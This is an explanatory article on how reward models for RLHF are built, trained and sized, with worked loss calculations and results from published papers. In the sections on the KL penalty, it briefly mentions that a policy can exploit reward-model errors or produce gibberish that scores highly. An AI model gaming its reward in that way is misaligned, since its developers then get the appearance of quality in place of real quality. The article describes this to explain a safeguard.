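# How reward models are built, and why their size often differs from the model they train

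## What is a reward model, and what is it for?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model during training. For language models, it takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a judgement of the answer's quality, usually a single number. Developers train it on human choices between answers, so a high score is a prediction that people would like the answer. They then adjust the language model being trained, called the policy, step by step so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. The reward model is usually a language model too, and it may be far smaller than the policy, about the same size, or far larger.

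### Language models and their size

A language model is a program that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation produces a whole answer. Training adjusts the numbers used in this calculation, which are called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters, and "6B" means six billion.

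A model's memory and computing needs depend largely on its parameter count. Every parameter takes up memory, and an ordinary model uses every parameter in the calculation for every token, so computation grows roughly in proportion to size. OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), used two bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 175B model takes up 350 gigabytes and a 6B model takes up 12 gigabytes. Training needs much more memory, since OpenAI also kept a second, more precise copy of the weights.

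### From predicting text to answering a request

GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI made InstructGPT, learned to predict the next word of internet text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that this is a different goal from doing what a user asks. Fortune (2022) gave the example of the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", to which the system might well respond by writing similar phrases instead of an explanation. That response is a plausible prediction, because a web page could easily contain a list of such phrases, but it is useless as an answer.

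Nobody has a formula for how well a text explains the moon landing to a child. Older automatic measures use simple rules to compare the text with a reference text, which is a poor test of whether a child would understand it. But people can usually tell which of two explanations they prefer, and RLHF uses those preferences.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Contractors write good replies to the moon prompt and other prompts, and the model learns to produce similar text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had roughly 13,000 training prompts for this stage. But good examples are expensive to write, and imitation gives the model no direct information about which of its own answers are better.

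So the developers next have the fine-tuned model generate several answers to the same prompt. Suppose that two of them run as follows:

- Answer A: "Some astronauts flew to the Moon in a big rocket. Two of them climbed down a ladder, walked about in the dust and then came home."
- Answer B: "The lunar module undocked from the command module and made a powered descent to the Sea of Tranquility."

Both answers are true, but a labeler with a six-year-old in mind picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label make one preference pair. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 training prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

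Labelers compare answers instead of scoring each one because comparisons are less noisy. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a December 2022 explainer from the AI company Hugging Face, says that people hold different standards, so their scores are noisy and inconsistent with one another. Comparisons still contain some noise. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

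The reward model learns from these pairs by minimizing a loss that falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. It can then score answers that no labeler has seen. To test how well reward models predict the choices of new labelers, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. The 69.6% figure is not far below the rate at which labelers agreed with each other, and a model probably could not do much better on labels this noisy.

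The policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, can now be trained. It generates a new answer to the moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The process then repeats with another prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning. A video game used as an environment already awards points, but developers have to build a reward model first, and the policy can learn to exploit that model's errors.

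For that reason developers usually subtract a penalty from the score. In OpenAI's version, leaving aside an extra term that keeps up the model's general language skills, the policy trains on

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to that answer, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model from which it started. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The starting model writes no answer of its own at this stage; it only supplies the probability of the text that the policy has produced.

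Suppose an answer scores 1.5, and the policy is now about 22,000 times as likely to produce it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10. Multiplying it by OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.2, which reduces the answer's reward to 1.3. Hugging Face warns that without a penalty, the policy can learn to produce gibberish that earns a high score.

It is less clear how much the penalty contributes in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's main early paper on the method, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the constant at 0.001. Their KL divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1, and they thought it might be wholly unnecessary.

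OpenAI said its procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data that went into GPT-3's original training. Yet its labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3B-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175B-parameter GPT-3.

### Why a model takes the place of people

A reward model scores answers during training because having people score them all, though possible in principle, would take too much work. In InstructGPT, each policy trained for 256,000 episodes, and each episode produced one answer that needed a score. Labelers had already ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 answers to build the reward model's training data, so scoring a single run by hand would have taken roughly as much work again. OpenAI used one reward model to train policies of three sizes, which required more than 750,000 scores, not counting trial runs and variants.

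Timing is probably the harder obstacle. People can't score the answers in advance, because the policy generates them during training and keeps changing. Each of OpenAI's runs had about five hundred iterations, with 512 answers in each. With human scorers, the machines would have stood idle at every iteration until all 512 were scored. Bai and colleagues describe collecting human feedback as slow and expensive even for the much smaller job of comparing a few snapshots of a policy.

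People still give some feedback after the reward model is built. Anthropic, for example, collected fresh comparisons of answers from its newest policies and updated both its reward models (which it calls preference models) and its policies about once a week. Between those updates, the reward model does all the scoring. It must process every answer the policy generates, so a larger reward model adds more computation to every training step.

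### How developers use the scores

Two reinforcement learning algorithms are common in this field. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI and Anthropic used in the work above, also trains a value model, a second network that predicts the reward an unfinished answer will receive. PPO then compares the actual score with that prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value model. It generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers to the moon prompt score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6, the average is 0.8, and training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely.

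A reward model can also improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. DeepMind used this method in Sparrow, the dialogue agent described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow generated eight candidate replies, four directly and four using web search results. Two reward models scored them, one trained on human preferences and the other on human judgements of whether a reply had broken a rule. The user saw only the reply with the best combined score.

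Best-of-n requires training only the reward model, but the system must then generate and score eight replies for each one it shows. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training but adds none when the model answers. DeepMind tried the two methods separately and together.

Reward models can also help choose which version of a trained model to keep. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their fine-tuned models by reward model score because they found that it predicted human preferences better than the usual measure of training progress.

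### Three developers, three choices of size

This leaves open how big the reward model should be. Hugging Face's 2022 explainer noted that the successful systems of the time used reward models of varying sizes relative to the models they trained. OpenAI paired a 175B policy with a 6B reward model. Anthropic, according to the explainer, used models from 10B to 52B for both roles, and DeepMind used its 70B model Chinchilla for both.

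The explainer's 10B figure for Anthropic looks like a mistake, since it elsewhere gives the range as 10 million to 52 billion. The developers' own papers show still more variation. Bai and colleagues report seven sizes, the smallest with 13 million parameters. In one set of experiments they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, and in another they trained all seven against a 52B reward model. OpenAI used the same 6B reward model for its smaller policies too, to save compute and keep training stable.

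| Developer | Policy | Reward model | Reward model's size relative to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (InstructGPT) | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | 6B | from about 5 times larger to about 29 times smaller |
| Anthropic, matched sizes | seven sizes, 13M to 52B | same as the policy | equal |
| Anthropic, one large reward model | seven sizes, 13M to 52B | 52B | from equal to 4,000 times larger |
| DeepMind (Sparrow) | 70B | 70B | equal |

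The policy and reward models in the last row are the same size, but they save memory by sharing layers. DeepMind froze the lower 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers so that the models could share them, and trained only the top 16.

Hugging Face also guessed that a reward model needs about as much capacity to understand a text as another model needs to write it. Its explainer offered no experiment in support, and the examples here give mixed evidence. Noticing that answer B is too hard for a six-year-old seems easier than writing answer A, which suggests that a small reward model could be enough.

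Reward models can miss factual errors. Bai and colleagues describe a test question about how American presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, while the other claims to have looked it up and says that a candidate needs 250 electoral votes, when the correct number is 270. Anthropic's reward models scored the false answer much higher. A model is unlikely to catch this error if it has not learned the correct number, but greater size alone did not prevent the error, since the 52B model also got it wrong. Bai and colleagues instead suspect that the reward models erred because Anthropic researchers had written the false answer by hand, whereas the reward models had trained only on text generated by models.

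OpenAI's InstructGPT challenges the intuition that a reward model should be as large as the model it trains. Its reward model had about 1/29 as many parameters as the 175B policy, yet labelers preferred the policy's outputs to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. That figure reflects the whole training procedure, including supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much a larger reward model would have helped.

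## How is a language model turned into one that gives scores?

To build a scalar reward model, developers take an existing language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model on preference pairs. The existing model, called the backbone, supplies almost all the parameters, so the reward model is about as large as its backbone.

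### Replacing the last layer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, which produces a list of numbers for each token. This list, called the hidden state, holds what the model has computed about the text up to that point. Its length, the hidden width, is typically 8,192 in a model of about 70B parameters. In ordinary use, a final layer (the unembedding layer) turns the hidden state into one score for each vocabulary entry, and these scores determine how likely each entry is to be the next token.

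For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the unembedding layer with one that has a single output. This new layer, the scalar head, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the numbers in the hidden state, $w_1$ to $w_d$ are the head's weights, and $d$ is the hidden width. With a width of 8,192, the head has 8,192 weights. The layer it replaces has 8,192 weights for every vocabulary entry, or about 410 million for a vocabulary of 50,000. A 70B model therefore gets slightly smaller when it becomes a reward model, and about one in 8.5 million of its parameters is new.

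The head uses the hidden state of the last token. These models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. At the first word of answer A, "Some", the model has no information about the rocket or the ladder. By the last token, it has processed the prompt and the whole answer. Developers usually append a special end-of-text token to every answer and compute the score from that token's hidden state.

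*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarization, reports the head's output at every token of one short summary. The output was -4.87 at the first token and stayed negative for most of the text, then reached 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Only the 0.65 counts as a score, because the training loss does not use the other outputs.

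An answer that hits the length limit before the policy produces an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of -1, which they suspect OpenAI had also done. This also made the policy less likely to produce rambling answers.

The head's weights start out random, so its first scores are meaningless. Training then adjusts the head and the backbone together. Once training is over, scoring an answer takes a single pass through the model, which writes no text. (Generative reward models keep the original last layer and write out their verdicts.)

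This design has changed little since InstructGPT. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it as the standard architecture. Its sample code uses Hugging Face's software library, where a developer can swap the layers by specifying one output label.

### Turning choices into a loss

A preference pair records which of two answers a labeler preferred, but it contains no score for either one. Developers therefore need a rule that connects two scores to a choice, and they usually use the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

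The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength $p$. The probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, judges pick A three times out of four. A scalar head can output negative numbers, which can't serve as strengths, so developers set $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. This is positive for any $r$. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$:

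$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

Training looks for the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The loss for one pair is then

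$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

where $r_c$ is the score of the answer that the labeler chose and $r_r$ is the score of the one they rejected.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.3 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 0.8, so the model assigns a probability of 0.69 to a labeler preferring A. If the labeler did prefer A, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the labeler preferred B, to which the model assigned a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17.

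The correction is also stronger when the model is more wrong. For each pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is negative, and its size is one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. That size is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 0.69 if the labeler chose B. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by 5 points, the size is less than 0.01, so the pair has almost no effect on the model.

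A wider gap doesn't always lower the loss. If 75 out of 100 labelers would pick A, the average loss is lowest when A leads by $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points. Any larger lead raises the loss on the 25 dissenting labels by more than it lowers the loss on the other 75. So the size of the gap should reflect how strongly opinion leans one way. Huang and colleagues tested this by comparing score gaps with accuracy. Their models were right more often when the gap was larger, but how often they were right did not closely match the probabilities from the formula. They attributed the mismatch to unusually varied test data.

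Some patterns of preference don't fit the formula. Suppose three labelers rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majority preferences. An appendix to *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) works through a similar cycle. The three score differences around the cycle must add up to zero, so if they are equal, each is zero. The reward model can do no better than predict a 50% chance for each answer in every pair.

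Exact probabilities may matter less than the order of the answers, though. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and they propose ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as an alternative. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-n, which uses only the top-ranked answer. But reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores, so two reward models with identical rankings can still train a policy differently.

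### Why the zero point is arbitrary

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model added 100 to both, giving answer A 101.3 and answer B 100.5, the difference would still be 0.8 and the loss would still be 0.37. Training therefore doesn't determine where zero falls. It does constrain the scale, since doubling both scores would increase the difference to 1.6 and raise the probability from 0.69 to 0.83.

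Results from Huang and colleagues suggest how much the zero point can shift between training runs. They trained a 2.8B reward model four times, changing only the random seed. Its average score on the test data varied with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, while its accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points.

Statisticians solve the same problem in Bradley-Terry models by adding a constraint. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores of all the compared items sum to zero. A reward model may have to score any possible answer, so it has no complete list of items, and developers use a reference set instead. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by labelers averaged zero. If those answers had averaged 0.7, answer A would drop from 1.3 to 0.6 and answer B from 0.5 to -0.2. Huang and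 colleagues did the same with human-written summaries and stored the shift as one extra parameter in the head.

Adding the same number to every score has no effect on best-of-n, and it cancels out in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. The version of GRPO in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale too. But the zero point matters when developers mix reward model scores with fixed numbers. For example, a score of -1 for an unfinished answer is a penalty only if finished answers tend to score above -1.

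The constant can also differ between prompts. Labelers compare answers to the same prompt, so the reward model could add 100 to every answer about the moon and subtract 100 from every answer about cooking without changing the loss. This could be a problem for anyone who uses the scores to pick the best answers from a dataset with many prompts.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether the prompt-level part of the score is just noise. They used 378 prompts with four answers each, and people had rated every answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models scored the answers, and the researchers kept each model's top 30%. The average rating of these answers was between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When the researchers centred the scores for each prompt by subtracting the average score of twelve other answers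 to the same prompt, the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

So the prompt-level part carried useful information even in the three models trained only on pairs, probably because good answers have similar features across prompts. Adding the same constant to every score is harmless, but centring the scores separately for each prompt can remove information needed to compare answers across prompts.

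### Rankings and shared batches

OpenAI had its labelers rank several answers at a time because this produces comparisons faster than having them judge separate pairs. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the longest rankings, with nine answers, each gave 36 pairs.

In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it could update the model on the same answer up to eight times. The model overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

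They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. The model scores each of the nine answers once, and those nine scores give all 36 differences. The loss is the average over the 36 pairs, and training updates the model once per batch. This stopped the overfitting and gave much better accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved a lot of computation, since the model didn't have to reprocess an answer for every pair. Lambert adds that averaging keeps prompts with long rankings from dominating the training. Each of OpenAI's batches held 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 pairs.

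In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its annotators sometimes edited the better answer to improve it. This gave three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Meta put the prompt and all its answers into one long text, with the answers in random order, and the reward model processed them together. This only approximates scoring the answers separately, but Meta found that it made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

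Another option is to model the whole ranking at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. If three answers have scores of 1.3, 0.5 and 0, the top answer is chosen first with probability 0.58 and the second is chosen next with probability 0.62, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.36. With two answers there is only one choice, and the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. Lambert describes Plackett-Luce as the basis for the reward model behind the early Starling chatbots.

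### Why training usually stops after one pass

*Nemotron-Cascade* describes a typical recent recipe. NVIDIA put a scalar head on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it on 82,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each batch had 256 pairs, so one pass over the data took about 320 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 2 × 10⁻⁶. With the optimizer NVIDIA used, an update changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, so the whole run probably moved each parameter by less than 0.001. NVIDIA also tried training for longer, but one pass gave the best results.

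Other developers have used similar recipes, including Meta for the models in *Llama 2* (2023).

| Source | Backbone | Training data | Batch | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6B | rankings for 33,000 prompts | 64 prompts | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| *Llama 2* | 70B | drawn from 2.9 million pairs | 512 pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | 92,858 pairs | 64 pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
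| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 72B | 82,000 pairs | 256 pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

A single pass through the training data is enough partly because the backbone already has most of the necessary skills. For example, it can follow a text about the moon landing and probably has some information about what six-year-olds understand. Training mainly has to teach it which qualities of a response should raise the score.

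More passes over the data can do harm because preference data contains little information for a model of this size. Each label is a choice between two answers, so it carries at most one bit. NVIDIA's whole dataset had at most 82,000 bits of preference information, and the model had 72 billion parameters, enough to memorize many individual pairs. Most pairs also have only one label, so the loss on them keeps falling as the model scores the chosen answer further above the other, even if the labeler chose the wrong one by mistake. On a second pass, the model can lower its loss by recognizing a pair and widening the gap between the two scores, without learning anything about quality.

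Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that changing the reward model's learning rate by up to 50% had little effect, but training it for several epochs made it clearly worse on held-out data. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on held-out examples also began to worsen after one epoch, but they continued for sixteen because people preferred the resulting answers.

The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls training for one epoch common practice, but cites several projects that got strong results with two or more, and its own experiments used one, two and three. The best number presumably depends on the amount of data, the noise in the labels and the learning rate, so developers have reason to check it on held-out pairs.

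### Margins and ratings

A plain preference label records which answer won but not by how much. For *Llama 2*, Meta asked annotators to say whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or whether they were unsure). It then added a margin $m$ to the loss, with a larger value for clearer preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

In the earlier example, where answer A leads by 0.8, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80, the same as if A trailed by 0.2 without a margin. The model already ranks the answers correctly, but training now pushes it harder to widen the gap between their scores.

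Meta found that margins made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference, which were already the easy cases. The finished model agreed with annotators on 81% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's helpfulness test, but on only 55% of the "negligibly better" pairs, which is not much better than guessing.

A year later, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less once there was more data. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting the margin from the reward model's confidence, which avoids the need to collect graded labels. Lambert concludes that no modified loss has become the standard.

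If people rate each answer from 0 to 4, the reward model can learn to predict the rating directly by minimizing the squared error. This is called regression, and it needs only one answer at a time. Some of these reward models have several outputs, one for helpfulness and the rest for other qualities.

Regression also sets the zero point of the scores. Suppose labelers rate answer A at 4 and answer B at 2, while the model outputs 1.3 and 0.5. The errors are -2.7 and -1.5, and the average squared error is 4.77. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this loss into two parts. The first measures errors in the gap between the answers' scores and is 0.36 here. The second is the squared error in the prompt's average score. The model's average is 0.9 and the labelers' is 3, so this part is 4.41. The Bradley-Terry loss has no equivalent of the second part.

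To test whether the second part helps, they trained small reward models (0.6B and 1.7B) with and without it, and had each one select the top 30% of answers from a large pool. At 1.7B, including the second part raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.12 points on the 0-to-4 scale, but lowered the model's accuracy at ranking answers to the same prompt from 76.1% to 75.3%. In a separate experiment on a different dataset, a regression model beat a Bradley-Terry model by 0.18 points on the same kind of selection.

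These results favour regression for filtering datasets. They are weaker evidence about training a policy, where most comparisons are between answers to the same prompt. The models were also tiny by current standards, and ratings are noisier than comparisons.

### Scores for each step

A single score at the end of an answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. Suppose a prompt asks how many eggs are left if someone buys three boxes of twelve and breaks five. The policy writes "3 × 12 = 38" and then "38 − 5 = 33". A Bradley-Terry reward model could learn to prefer a correct solution over this one, but its score wouldn't show that the error is in the multiplication.

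A process reward model outputs a judgement after each step. In the version Lambert describes, people label every step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the head has three outputs instead of one. With a hidden width of 8,192, the head has 24,576 weights, which is still a negligible share of the model. In the egg problem, the first step is incorrect. The second could be labelled correct because its subtraction is right, even though the final answer is wrong.

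The loss is calculated separately for each step, so it doesn't require a second answer. With right-or-wrong labels, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true label. For the incorrect step "3 × 12 = 38", the loss is 2.3 if the model assigns a 90% probability to "right", and 0.1 if it assigns 90% to "wrong".

Labeling every step takes more work than checking the final answer. An outcome reward model avoids this by using only the final result. It makes a prediction at every token, but every token in a solution has the same training label. Here, they are all labeled "incorrect" because 33 is not the right answer. These labels are easy to produce when a program can check the result, but they are noisy because correct steps in a failed solution get the wrong label.

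### Training only small added matrices

All the methods so far adjust every parameter in the backbone, which requires far more memory than running the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the backbone's weights frozen and trains small additions to them. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights, or matrices. For a frozen matrix $W$ with 8,192 rows and columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices and adds their product:

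$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has 8,192 rows and 4 columns, and $A$ has 4 rows and 8,192 columns, together they contain 65,536 weights, about a thousandth of the 67 million in $W$. The number 4 is the rank, which developers can raise to make the additions more flexible.

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini models. With LoRA, they trained less than 0.1% of the reward models' parameters. Training used 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. After training, they added the product $BA$ to the original weights once, which left a reward model of the usual size. So LoRA reduces the memory and time needed to train a large reward model, but not what is needed to run it while the policy trains.

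They also concluded that LoRA comes closer to full fine-tuning as the backbone grows. The table shows LoRA's accuracy minus that of full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for the three tasks where they tested rank 4 on all three sizes of PaLM 2.

| Task | Smallest (XXS) | Middle (XS) | Largest (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more helpful answer | -2.4 | -0.2 | -1.0 |
| Choosing the better summary | -2.2 | -1.3 | +1.0 |
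| Judging actions in a phone interface | +1.4 | +1.1 | -1.9 |

The first two rows broadly support their conclusion, but the third contradicts it. The differences are small enough that some could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that LoRA usually stays within about two points of full fine-tuning, and that the evidence for a trend with size is weaker.

Some of the gap may also come from the training settings. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives an example from a related task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. A better learning rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points to 84.5%, a statistical tie with full fine-tuning at 84.1%. That gain is about as large as most of the gaps in the table.

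## Which model should a reward model be built from?

Developers nearly always build a reward model from a language model that can already follow instructions. This starting model may be a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning or a model from another company, and some developers first train it on extra preference data. The starting model sets the reward model's size and affects which errors the reward model can detect and which values its scores favour.

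| Starting point | What it brings | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No leanings from earlier training | Preference data is far too small to teach language |
| Pretrained base model | Language skills and factual knowledge | It has seen few conversations |
| The policy's own SFT checkpoint | Same tokens and style of text as the policy | Same gaps in knowledge as the policy |
| Another developer's instruction-tuned model | Free choice of size and skills | Different tokens, and leanings from someone else's training |
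| A model with extra preference training | Better results when human labels are scarce | High cost, and the advantage may fade |

### Why developers don't start from nothing

A reward model that starts with random weights would have to learn everything from preference labels, including what "rocket" and "ladder" mean, how sentences work and what a six-year-old can follow. Each label carries at most one bit, so the labels in NVIDIA's whole dataset come to about 10 kilobytes at most, as much as a few pages of plain text. That is less than two bits for each entry in a vocabulary of 50,000. The network would more likely memorize the pairs or pick up a crude signal such as the length of the answer.

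The answers contain far more information than the labels, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't train the network to predict the answers' text. Pretraining uses next-token prediction, so it can teach a model a great deal from text without any labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 7B model already trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Even if the model had learned only one bit from each token, it would have learned almost 50 million times as much information as NVIDIA's labels contain.

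Small reward models can learn from scratch when the task is simple enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared short video clips of the behaviour, and small networks with random starting weights learned to predict their choices from a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons. Those networks took in a small screen image or a short list of positions and speeds. They had to learn something like whether the robot was moving forward, which requires no knowledge of language.

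When a developer describes a language reward model as newly trained, usually only the scalar head is new. Even Dou and colleagues, who trained reward models on trillions of tokens, started from existing language models.

### What instruction tuning adds

A pretrained base model has already learned language, unlike a model with random weights. But it can be poor at scoring answers, because most of its training text isn't conversation between a user and an assistant.

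Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, measured how much the later stages of training help. They used Tulu 3 8B because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made it from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had released a checkpoint from every stage. The first stage is SFT, and the second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

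The researchers trained a reward model from each checkpoint on the same preference data, then tested each one on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers in four categories. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would get about 50% right.

| Backbone | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
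| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT and DPO | 81.6 | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 80.2 | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 |

The base model did well on ordinary chat, where the better answer is usually obvious. On the hard chat questions it was barely better than guessing, and SFT raised its accuracy there by 17 points. The later stages lost some of that gain. The drop in reasoning surprised the researchers, since the last stage trains mathematical skills. They note that only 31% of the reasoning pairs are about mathematics, and the rest are about code.

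Every instruction-tuned checkpoint beat the base model by at least 7 points, which is strong evidence for using one. The evidence for stopping at SFT is weaker because it comes from a single series of checkpoints. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had also gone through preference training, scored 83.2, only one point below the SFT checkpoint.

The starting point may also matter less with more preference data. Ouyang and colleagues built the final InstructGPT reward model from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language tasks, and they reported similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or from their SFT model. They had rankings for 33,000 prompts, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues used a small dataset and acknowledged that larger ones might change the results.

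An SFT checkpoint of the policy is convenient because the developer already has it, and it was trained on the kind of prompts and answers it will score. But it probably has the same gaps in knowledge as the policy, so it will tend to miss the policy's factual errors. The reward model will also be the same size as the policy, unless the developer has trained SFT models of several sizes.

### Comparing instruction-tuned backbones

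Llama models were the usual choice for some time. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were built from them. To test whether this was a good default, Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5B to 10.3B parameters. They used the same training data for all of them and tuned the learning rate for each. Within each of three size groups, the best starting model beat the Llama model by 3% to 14%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 models were consistently better than Llama models of similar size.

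The search took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so the researchers also looked for a way to choose that needed less compute. They compared reward model accuracy with the backbones' published results on 33 benchmarks. Several benchmarks correlated strongly with accuracy (0.8 or higher), and the strongest correlation was with a test of whether one statement follows from another. But the top models on these benchmarks often weren't the top reward models, because a benchmark can separate good backbones from bad ones without identifying the best few.

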